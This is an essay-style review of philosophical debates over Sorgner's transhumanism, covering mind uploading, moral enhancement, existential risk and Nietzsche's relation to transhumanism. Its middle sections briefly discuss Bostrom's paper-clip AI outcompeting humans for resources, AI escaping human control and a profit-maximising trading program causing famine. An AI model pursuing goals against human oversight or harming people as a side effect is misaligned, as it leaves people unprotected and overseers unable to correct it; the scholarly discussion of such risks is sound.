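In the abstract of *Transhumanism Without Mind Uploading and Immortality*, Sorgner (2021) adds that even a successful upload would not make anyone immortal. On the podcast, he extends the book's point about the solar system to the universe, arguing that no hard drive will survive if the universe collapses. That is true, but people who hope for uploading would probably be satisfied with living for a million years.

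White asks whether people whose brains had been replaced by computers would be machines or humans. On Sorgner's principles, the label matters less than whether the resulting being could suffer. He remarks on the podcast that the body replaces all its cells every seven years while memory and personality survive, so the information cannot belong to particular cells. This is wrong about the brain, because most cortical neurons last a lifetime. Still, suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons with silicon one at a time and she went on talking and joking as before. If silicon cannot support consciousness, she would cease to be a person at some point, and Sorgner has no test for determining when.

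### Moral enhancement

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral feelings evolved for life in small groups. People readily sympathise with someone in front of them, but find it very hard to feel for billions not yet born. People now live in enormous states, with technologies they do not properly control and problems such as climate change that nobody can solve alone. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs biomedical means of strengthening traits such as altruism and the sense of justice.

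Sorgner objects that if the aim is to prevent extinction quickly, governments would have to use these means worldwide, even on people who refused them. He argues that this would undermine negative freedom, and he sees "totalitarian tendencies" in it (p. 29, quoted by Nyholm). Schussler gives the example of the "God Machine" that Savulescu and Persson once imagined. This computer would monitor everyone's thoughts and intentions, and some people might be connected to it without their consent.

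The strength of the objection depends on the danger. Slowing climate change may only require a majority of voters to care somewhat more about their grandchildren, and a government could offer them a safe treatment without forcing it on the rest. But if one malicious biologist could release a deadly virus, a voluntary programme would be nearly useless, because the biologist would be very unlikely to sign up. Persson and Savulescu do seem to need compulsion in this case, and Sorgner's objection is strongest here.

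It does not apply to voluntary moral enhancement. A father who takes a drug to be more patient with his children is using his negative freedom, and weak transhumanism gives no reason to stop him. Sorgner instead doubts that science will produce effective treatments of this kind in the near future (p. 87, quoted by Balistreri).

Sorgner puts more hope in improving behaviour indirectly. If moral progress depends on cognitive progress, as he thinks some data suggest, then drugs or genes that improve thinking might improve behaviour too (pp. 86–87). Balistreri's point about sympathy matters here, since a person who does not care about strangers may, if made cleverer, become better at ignoring them. Persson and Savulescu warned in a 2008 article that cognitive enhancement could make things worse by speeding up the science that lets a few people do enormous harm.

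Garasic asks whether the Covid-19 pandemic changed Sorgner's mind. During the pandemic, some scholars argued for compulsory moral enhancement to make people who left vaccination to others less selfish. Garasic has criticised earlier arguments of this kind, but he wonders how far individual choice should give way to society's needs.

Sorgner's written reply to him deals with future generations and the environment instead. On the podcast, recorded in February 2022, Sorgner is unsure whether compulsory vaccination is appropriate. He also says that a genetic modification that serves the same proper goals as education should count as a moral duty, "or maybe even as a legal duty". This is hard to reconcile with the book, where weak transhumanism implies no moral or legal duties. He may have been thinking aloud, but the remark suggests that he opposes compulsion more firmly for moral enhancement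 than for enhancement in general.

### Nyholm on existential risk

Nyholm shares Sorgner's fear of coercion, but he finds no answer in the book to the reasoning that led Persson and Savulescu to their conclusion. Sorgner also sees humans as products of evolution, so Nyholm asks whether he thinks evolution has prepared them for nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Nyholm suggests that great enthusiasm for new technologies, combined with silence on this question, might itself be the most dangerous idea in the world.

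Nyholm had raised a similar problem in his book *Humans and Robots* (2020). People treat machines as if they had human qualities, and they overestimate some of a machine's abilities while underestimating others. He concludes that either developers must take many precautions they do not take now, or people must become better at dealing with the machines. Sorgner could have used the first option to make a good reply, accepting that human psychology is badly suited to modern technology but still rejecting moral enhancement because changing the technology is easier and less oppressive.

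Nyholm's main example is a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The rules required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to pass the report straight up the chain of command, where his superiors could have prepared a counterattack. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false and broke the rules. Nyholm calls the system a basic form of AI. Whether or not the term fits, the system was a fairly limited machine, not a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human), and it might have helped to start a nuclear war.

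Petrov's case is better evidence for Nyholm's concern about technology than for Persson and Savulescu's remedy of moral enhancement. Petrov had ordinary good judgement without it, and the trouble came from a faulty system and a rule that required him to trust that system.

Nyholm also thinks AI's carbon footprint could make it an existential threat by contributing to climate change. This part of his case is less developed. To support it, he would have to show how much AI contributes to warming and that the warming could endanger humanity as a whole.

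Nyholm's other criticism is that the book often cites Nick Bostrom's early, hopeful essays on transhumanism but does not discuss *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom warns that advanced AI could escape human control. When Nyholm made this point at the symposium, the futurist David Wood replied from the audience that all of Bostrom's work contains both hope and worry. Nyholm accepted this but maintained that the optimistic themes had attracted the most attention early on and the risks later. Leaving out *Superintelligence* is still a serious omission for a book first published in 2016.

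### Sorgner's answer and his view of AI in 2026

Sorgner's written reply, from about 2022, begins with the five great extinctions before humans existed, the worst of which killed up to 96 per cent of species. He then discusses an example from a 2003 paper by Bostrom, in which a powerful AI told to make paper clips competes with humans for resources and wins. Sorgner finds this frightening but believes that strong AI, a system with the full range of human abilities, is still far away. The systems he lists each do one thing well. Deep Blue played chess, Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaGo played Go. He asks whether a strong AI would also have to play tennis and give massages.

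A machine does not need every human ability to be dangerous, so the tennis question is irrelevant. Sorgner partly concedes this with the example of a trading program that only maximises profit, and might buy so much Ethiopian wheat that prices soar and people starve. He calls this a real threat but not an existential one, since the program could not kill most of a species. A virus as infectious as the omicron variant and as deadly as Ebola might do so, and he thinks genome editing has made such a virus fairly easy to create.

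That last admission helps Persson and Savulescu more than Sorgner seems to notice, because biotechnology is the field he most wants governments to fund. He proposes that political institutions study existential threats while protecting freedom, equality and solidarity. They should not become a totalitarian system whose chief goal is to prevent disaster, or neglect people who are suffering now. These are sensible limits on precaution, but he does not say which precautions he would accept within them. He also does not answer Nyholm's question about whether evolution has prepared us for what we build.

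His picture of specialised AI is now out of date. Each system he listed did one job, but a single general-purpose model can now write software, work through mathematical problems and hold a conversation. The dispute about existential risk also depends on what such systems would do with their abilities and whether people could stop them.

Sorgner has become more dismissive of the risk. In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, Sorgner (2026) calls it "highly implausible" to regard AI systems as an existential threat. He argues that the threat presupposes a strong AI or a superintelligence in the near future, and that a strong AI would need consciousness, emotions and aims of its own. He adds that not even digital life exists at present, since a computer virus has no metabolism. He would start to suspect that a machine had intentions if a self-driving car decided to go to the North Sea to enjoy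 the air.

Sorgner's own trading program is the best counterexample to this. It has no metabolism or desires, yet in his story it causes a famine. Bostrom's paper-clip machine is also dangerous without hating anyone. Sorgner has good reasons to doubt that machines will soon become conscious, but he needs a separate argument that unconscious machines cannot cause a catastrophe.

The chapter connects the fear of AI with what Sorgner calls classic transhumanism. The movement's intellectual home was Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Sorgner names Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as its champions in Silicon Valley. He criticises its libertarian politics and its talk of perfection and immortality. He suspects that warnings about superintelligence distract people from more pressing questions, such as who owns digital data and where it is stored. That may be true of some companies, but it hardly applies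 to Nyholm, who began with a Soviet early-warning system. A warning can also be correct even if the person giving it has something to gain.

Sorgner's alternative, which he calls Euro-Transhumanism, aims at longer healthy lives and many ways of living well. He wants a European public institution to collect comprehensive personal data and use the profits to fund universal health insurance. Algorithms would do most of the monitoring, and humans would see the data only in exceptional cases. He accepts that this could amount to a European version of China's social credit system, although he prefers the name "data social contract" and wants it to serve the population instead of an autocratic state.

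This is a startling proposal from someone who rejected compulsory moral enhancement because of its totalitarian tendencies. Sorgner reasonably trusts a democratic institution more than a for-profit company, but an authoritarian party could win an election and would then have the data. In a criticism of *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* that Schussler and Balistreri summarise, the philosopher Steven Umbrello argues that Sorgner treats technologies as mere tools and so overestimates our ability to control them. Umbrello says that once a technology has spread through a society, it is difficult to remove even when it does harm.

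## Whether Nietzsche was a forerunner of transhumanism

In the fourth chapter of *On Transhumanism*, Sorgner argues that transhumanism has much more in common with Friedrich Nietzsche than Nick Bostrom allows. In a 2005 history of the movement, Bostrom saw only "surface-level similarities" between the posthuman and the overhuman (*Übermensch*), Nietzsche's name for a figure who surpasses present-day humans. Nietzsche, he wrote, had hoped for "soaring personal growth and cultural refinement" in a few exceptional people, not a technological transformation. Bostrom thought that transhumanism, with its concern for individual liberty and everyone's welfare, probably owed at least as much to the utilitarian John Stuart Mill (quoted in Horvath and Lovász, *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, 2025).

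### The similarities

In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, Sorgner (2009) replied that the similarities between Nietzsche's thought and transhumanism are fundamental. He was comparing two sets of ideas, not tracing how one led to the other, and he still calls the relation a "structural analogy" in his reply to the symposium on *On Transhumanism*. In the book, he calls Nietzsche a "progenitor of transhumanism" (p. 57, quoted by Knoll), which suggests that transhumanism descends from Nietzsche, although his arguments concern only resemblance.

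Sorgner begins with human nature, which Bostrom calls a "work-in-progress". Nietzsche thought that everything in the world consists of centres of power striving to grow stronger, so no species stays the same for ever. He often attacked Darwin, but on Sorgner's reading he accepted evolution and disagreed with Darwin about what drives living things. Nietzsche held that they strive for power, and that the struggle to survive is only a marginal case of seeking power.

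Sorgner finds the same flexibility about values in Nietzsche and Bostrom. Bostrom wants transhumanists to be willing to revise their "beliefs and assumptions", and Nietzsche wrote a history of how moral values had changed. Nyholm doubts that these are the same. Bostrom firmly endorses critical thinking, science and self-improvement, and expects only our knowledge to change, as when a doctor stops prescribing a drug after a bad trial but still values health. The similarity is mostly verbal, because Nietzsche wanted to revalue all values, whereas Bostrom wrote that posthuman values "can be our current values", a line that Hauskeller (2010) quotes against Sorgner in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*.

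Respect for science is a better link between Nietzsche and transhumanism. Nietzsche expected a scientific spirit to govern the coming centuries and hoped that his philosophy would appeal to it. According to Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, he even wanted to study natural science in Paris to prove one of his doctrines. Horvath and Lovász object that Nietzsche distrusted people who idolise science and that he compared the scientist to the priest. These claims are compatible, because Nietzsche could admire scientific methods without expecting science to redeem anyone, as some transhumanists seem to expect.

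Sorgner's most specific comparison is with FM-2030, who expected transhumans to give way to a new posthuman species. Sorgner sees Nietzsche's "higher human", of whom Goethe is the best example, as the equivalent of the transhuman. Higher humans have rare gifts by luck and develop them by hard work, but cannot pass them on to their children. If many of them lived at once, and other conditions that Nietzsche left vague were met, several couples might have children who belonged to a new species, the overhumans. Sorgner concedes that the overhuman does not match Bostrom's posthuman, who may still belong to our species.

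### Technology and direct influence

Nietzsche never proposed technological means of producing the overhuman. Sorgner concedes this but adds that Nietzsche did not exclude them. In the book he says "it cannot be ruled out" that Nietzsche would have favoured genetic engineering, given his esteem for science and courage (p. 64, quoted by Knoll).

Sorgner's 2010 article makes a stronger argument, that Nietzsche relied on education to bring about the overhuman and would probably have approved of genetic enhancement too, because the two have the same structure, in which parents decide for a child. Rodríguez González, in *The Problematic Coherence of a Nietzschean Transhumanism*, points out that Nietzsche's idea of education is almost the reverse. His free spirits break away from the teachers who formed them, including the ones they loved, and parents can hardly do that for a child.

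Rodríguez González also thinks that Nietzsche's self-overcoming demands effort, while people receive technological improvements passively. That is true of an edited embryo, but less true of a student who takes a stimulant to study Greek, since she still has to make an effort to learn it.

Nietzsche's remarks on breeding are better evidence for Sorgner's guess. Horvath and Lovász cite *Beyond Good and Evil*, where Nietzsche wants future philosophers to end the "gruesome rule of chance" in human history through breeding and cultivation. Knoll, in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, adds that the scientist Josef Paneth lent Nietzsche a book by Francis Galton, the founder of modern eugenics. Nietzsche might well have been interested in embryo selection. But he wanted philosophers to direct the breeding of humanity, which is very different from Sorgner's picture of parents making private choices.

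In *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, Bohan, a historian of transhumanism, argues that Sorgner has not met the burden of proof. She counts at least eighteen articles and chapters on the question and finds none that cites a passage where Nietzsche champions technology as a way past human limits. Since she considers that aim indispensable to transhumanism, she calls him a "weak proto-transhumanist" who deserves a brief mention in histories of the movement. She is right that it proves very little to say Nietzsche "did not exclude" using technology this way, because he also did not exclude many things he never considered.

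Her other argument is less persuasive. She says experts disagree so much about Nietzsche that his works are too ambiguous to be closely linked with transhumanism. But experts disagree about Plato too, and nobody doubts that he had successors.

Max More co-founded extropianism, the first large transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s. His paper *The overhuman in the transhuman* (2010) supports Sorgner's parallels and adds that Nietzsche directly influenced transhumanist ideas, because he influenced More. Bohan traces this influence in detail. In a 1990 essay, More quoted Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra asking a crowd what they have done to overcome the human being. More also took from Nietzsche the idea that nihilism, the collapse of the old values, is only a stage on the way to new ones. Bohan also sees Nietzsche's influence in the swagger of the extropians, whose founding principles had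 initials that spelled out "BEST DO IT".

More admits that he borrowed selectively from Nietzsche. He left out the eternal recurrence, the idea that every life repeats endlessly without change, because he thought it denied progress. Bohan accepts More's account but stresses that it concerns one man and one branch of the movement. That seems slightly too dismissive, since More wrote some of the movement's founding texts. Sorgner set out to show a resemblance between Nietzsche's thought and transhumanism, but More's debt to Nietzsche is better documented than most of the parallels.

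### Who the overhuman is

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche's philosophical story of 1883–85, Zarathustra calls the human being a rope between animal and overhuman. Sorgner asks how anyone could understand this except in an evolutionary sense. Knoll persuasively replies that Zarathustra chooses the image to suit his audience, people in a market place who are waiting for a tightrope walker. Zarathustra is also a fictional character, and his opinions need not be Nietzsche's. Hauskeller and Bohan go further and suggest that Nietzsche may have meant the overhuman ironically. Bohan notes that Zarathustra mocks believers and then preaches a new belief himself.

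Knoll prefers to rely on Nietzsche's last books, in which Nietzsche speaks in his own voice. In *The Anti-Christ*, Nietzsche calls the human being an "endpoint" and asks what type of human people should breed, not what should replace humanity. He says that overhumans of a kind have already appeared by luck in various cultures. In *Ecce Homo*, he insults the "scholarly cattle" who suspected him of Darwinism because he used the word "overhuman". Sorgner bases his account of the evolutionary step on Nietzsche's unpublished notebooks, so Knoll has the better evidence about Nietzsche's final view. Knoll allows that Nietzsche may have toyed with the idea of a new species while writing *Zarathustra*.

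If Knoll is right, the comparison with FM-2030 fails, because FM-2030's posthumans are a new species. Bostrom's posthumans may be a closer match because they can remain human, but he expects their capacities to come from advanced technology. Nietzsche's example of an overhuman is Cesare Borgia, a ruthless Renaissance nobleman who had no technology that his enemies lacked. The overhuman of Nietzsche's last books therefore doesn't closely resemble either kind of posthuman.

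### Suffering and longer life

The transhumanist David Pearce wants to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Rodríguez González thinks that milder forms of this wish are central to transhumanist ethics, and that this is a nearly unbeatable argument against a Nietzschean transhumanism. Nietzsche held that pleasure and pain are inseparable, and that strong people can affirm even the terrible parts of existence. In Nietzsche's view, the wish to remove suffering expresses resentment against life.

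Horvath and Lovász base a similar argument on *amor fati*, the love of fate, which they consider arguably Nietzsche's central idea. They accuse Sorgner of choosing only the passages that suit him. He cites Goethe as a model of self-improvement, for example, but ignores Nietzsche's praise of Goethe's "joyful and trusting fatalism".

They go too far, however, when they say that the love of fate rules out any Nietzschean transhumanism. In the same passage, Nietzsche praises Goethe for having disciplined and created himself. Nietzsche also spent years moving between the Alps and the Mediterranean in search of a climate that would ease his illness. If loving fate meant leaving everything as it is, it would forbid education and moving for one's health too. The love of fate does conflict with Pearce's project, but much less with weak transhumanism, which does not promise anyone a painless life.

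Life extension is harder for Sorgner to reconcile with Nietzsche. Hauskeller reports that Nietzsche thought most people die too late, because they never learned to live, and scorned immortality for "every Peter and Paul". In 2010 Sorgner answered that Nietzsche attacked only the Christian version of immortality, with its immortal soul and afterlife. But the remark about Peter and Paul is about who would receive immortality, so it applies just as well to an anti-ageing pill that everyone could afford.

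After Bohan returned to the point, Sorgner said plainly that Nietzsche did not favour longer life. He now relies on the "last human", Zarathustra's portrait of people who want small pleasures, health and a long life. Sorgner thinks that Nietzsche described the majority correctly, and that transhumanists agree with Nietzsche when they say that most people would live better with more healthy years. However, Nietzsche meant the last human as a warning, so he and the transhumanists agree about what people want but not about whether they should want it.

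### Equality and the two ideals

Among the critics, Knoll comes closest to Sorgner's view. He calls Nietzsche a precursor, though an "anti-egalitarian and aristocratic" one, because human enhancement is central to Nietzsche's thought. Nietzsche called equal rights for everyone a "poisonous doctrine" and blamed Christianity for spreading it. He also believed that higher humans and high culture require some form of slavery. Knoll observes that Aristotle had already imagined tools that would make slaves unnecessary, yet Nietzsche seems not to have considered that machines might do the work, which is a strange omission for a supposed forerunner of transhumanism.

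A forerunner does not have to share all his successors' opinions, but Sorgner's own transhumanism depends on freedom and equality, and its commitment to equality cannot have come from Nietzsche. Nyholm points out that the book traces transhumanism to an English tradition linked to Darwin and Mill (p. 40), although Nietzsche was hostile to most English philosophy. Hauskeller notes, for example, that Nietzsche called Mill a "blockhead".

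In the 2010 article, Sorgner describes Nietzsche's politics as a vision of two classes, in which a few people create culture and the rest look after practical needs. He finds this unappealing, and warns that an overly libertarian transhumanism could lead to a similar division between the enhanced and everyone else. He also suspects that Bostrom kept his distance from Nietzsche because many people wrongly connect Nietzsche with the Nazis. Sorgner points out that Nietzsche despised anti-Semites and wanted a united Europe. Bostrom may have worried about this association, but the reasons he gave, about technology and liberty, do not depend on it.

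In reply to Rodríguez González, Sorgner says that nobody needs to choose between the ideal of comfort and health and the ideal of risking everything for one great goal. A liberal and social-democratic society, he argues, has room for people who pursue either. Such people can live side by side in practice, but a liberal society also treats the two ideals as equals, which Nietzsche objected to. Sorgner accepts that his position here is "not fully Nietzschean".

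### What remains of the claim

These concessions leave little of the "decisive similarities" that the book finds "on a fundamental level" (p. 57, quoted by Bohan). Nietzsche and the transhumanists agree that human nature is unfinished, that humans have no divine rank, and that people should try to surpass what they are. This likeness is more than superficial, because it puts both at odds with a long religious and philosophical tradition. But they disagree about the means, who should benefit, and what would count as an improvement. Nietzsche can fairly be called a forerunner in the sense that he helped prepare the way for transhumanism and inspired More, but he did not anticipate the transhumanist programme.

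Sorgner also suggested in 2009 that transhumanists lack a reason for wanting posthumans and that Nietzsche could supply one. For Nietzsche, the overhuman gives life a meaning that does not depend on an afterlife, and a scientifically minded person might likewise find meaning in being "the ancestor of a posthuman". Some people probably would, but Rodríguez González reads the eternal recurrence as ruling out any attempt to justify the present by a better future, which is what an ancestor of posthumans would be doing. Sorgner had argued in a 2010 reply to More that the overhuman and the recurrence are logically separable. He may be right, but without the recurrence, the hope for posthumans looks more like the religious hopes that Nietzsche wanted to replace.

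Sorgner has also used Nietzsche against the philosopher Michael Sandel, who thinks good parents accept children as they come. In a 2016 article summarised by Horvath and Lovász, Sorgner cites research linking narcissism to too much unconditional love in childhood, and recommends Nietzsche's virtue of truthfulness, which lets parents make demands as well as give praise. This is sensible advice, but it barely addresses Sandel's view, since he approves of parents improving their children through education and objects only to doing it through genes.

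Evans welcomes this discussion of intellectual origins because the field does not examine its own roots often enough, but faults Sorgner for paying too little attention to posthuman and ecological concerns. Horvath and Lovász similarly object that Sorgner's Nietzsche wants to remake nature and never respects it.

Because "posthuman" has two meanings, Evans also proposes calling the being that would come after the transhuman "post-transhuman", or "posthuman" with a small raised T. The journal left out the T, so the second label was printed as plain "posthuman". The distinction would help in the Nietzsche debate, since Sorgner compares the overhuman with FM-2030's future species, not with the posthuman of Katherine Hayles, who thinks that we have been posthuman all along.
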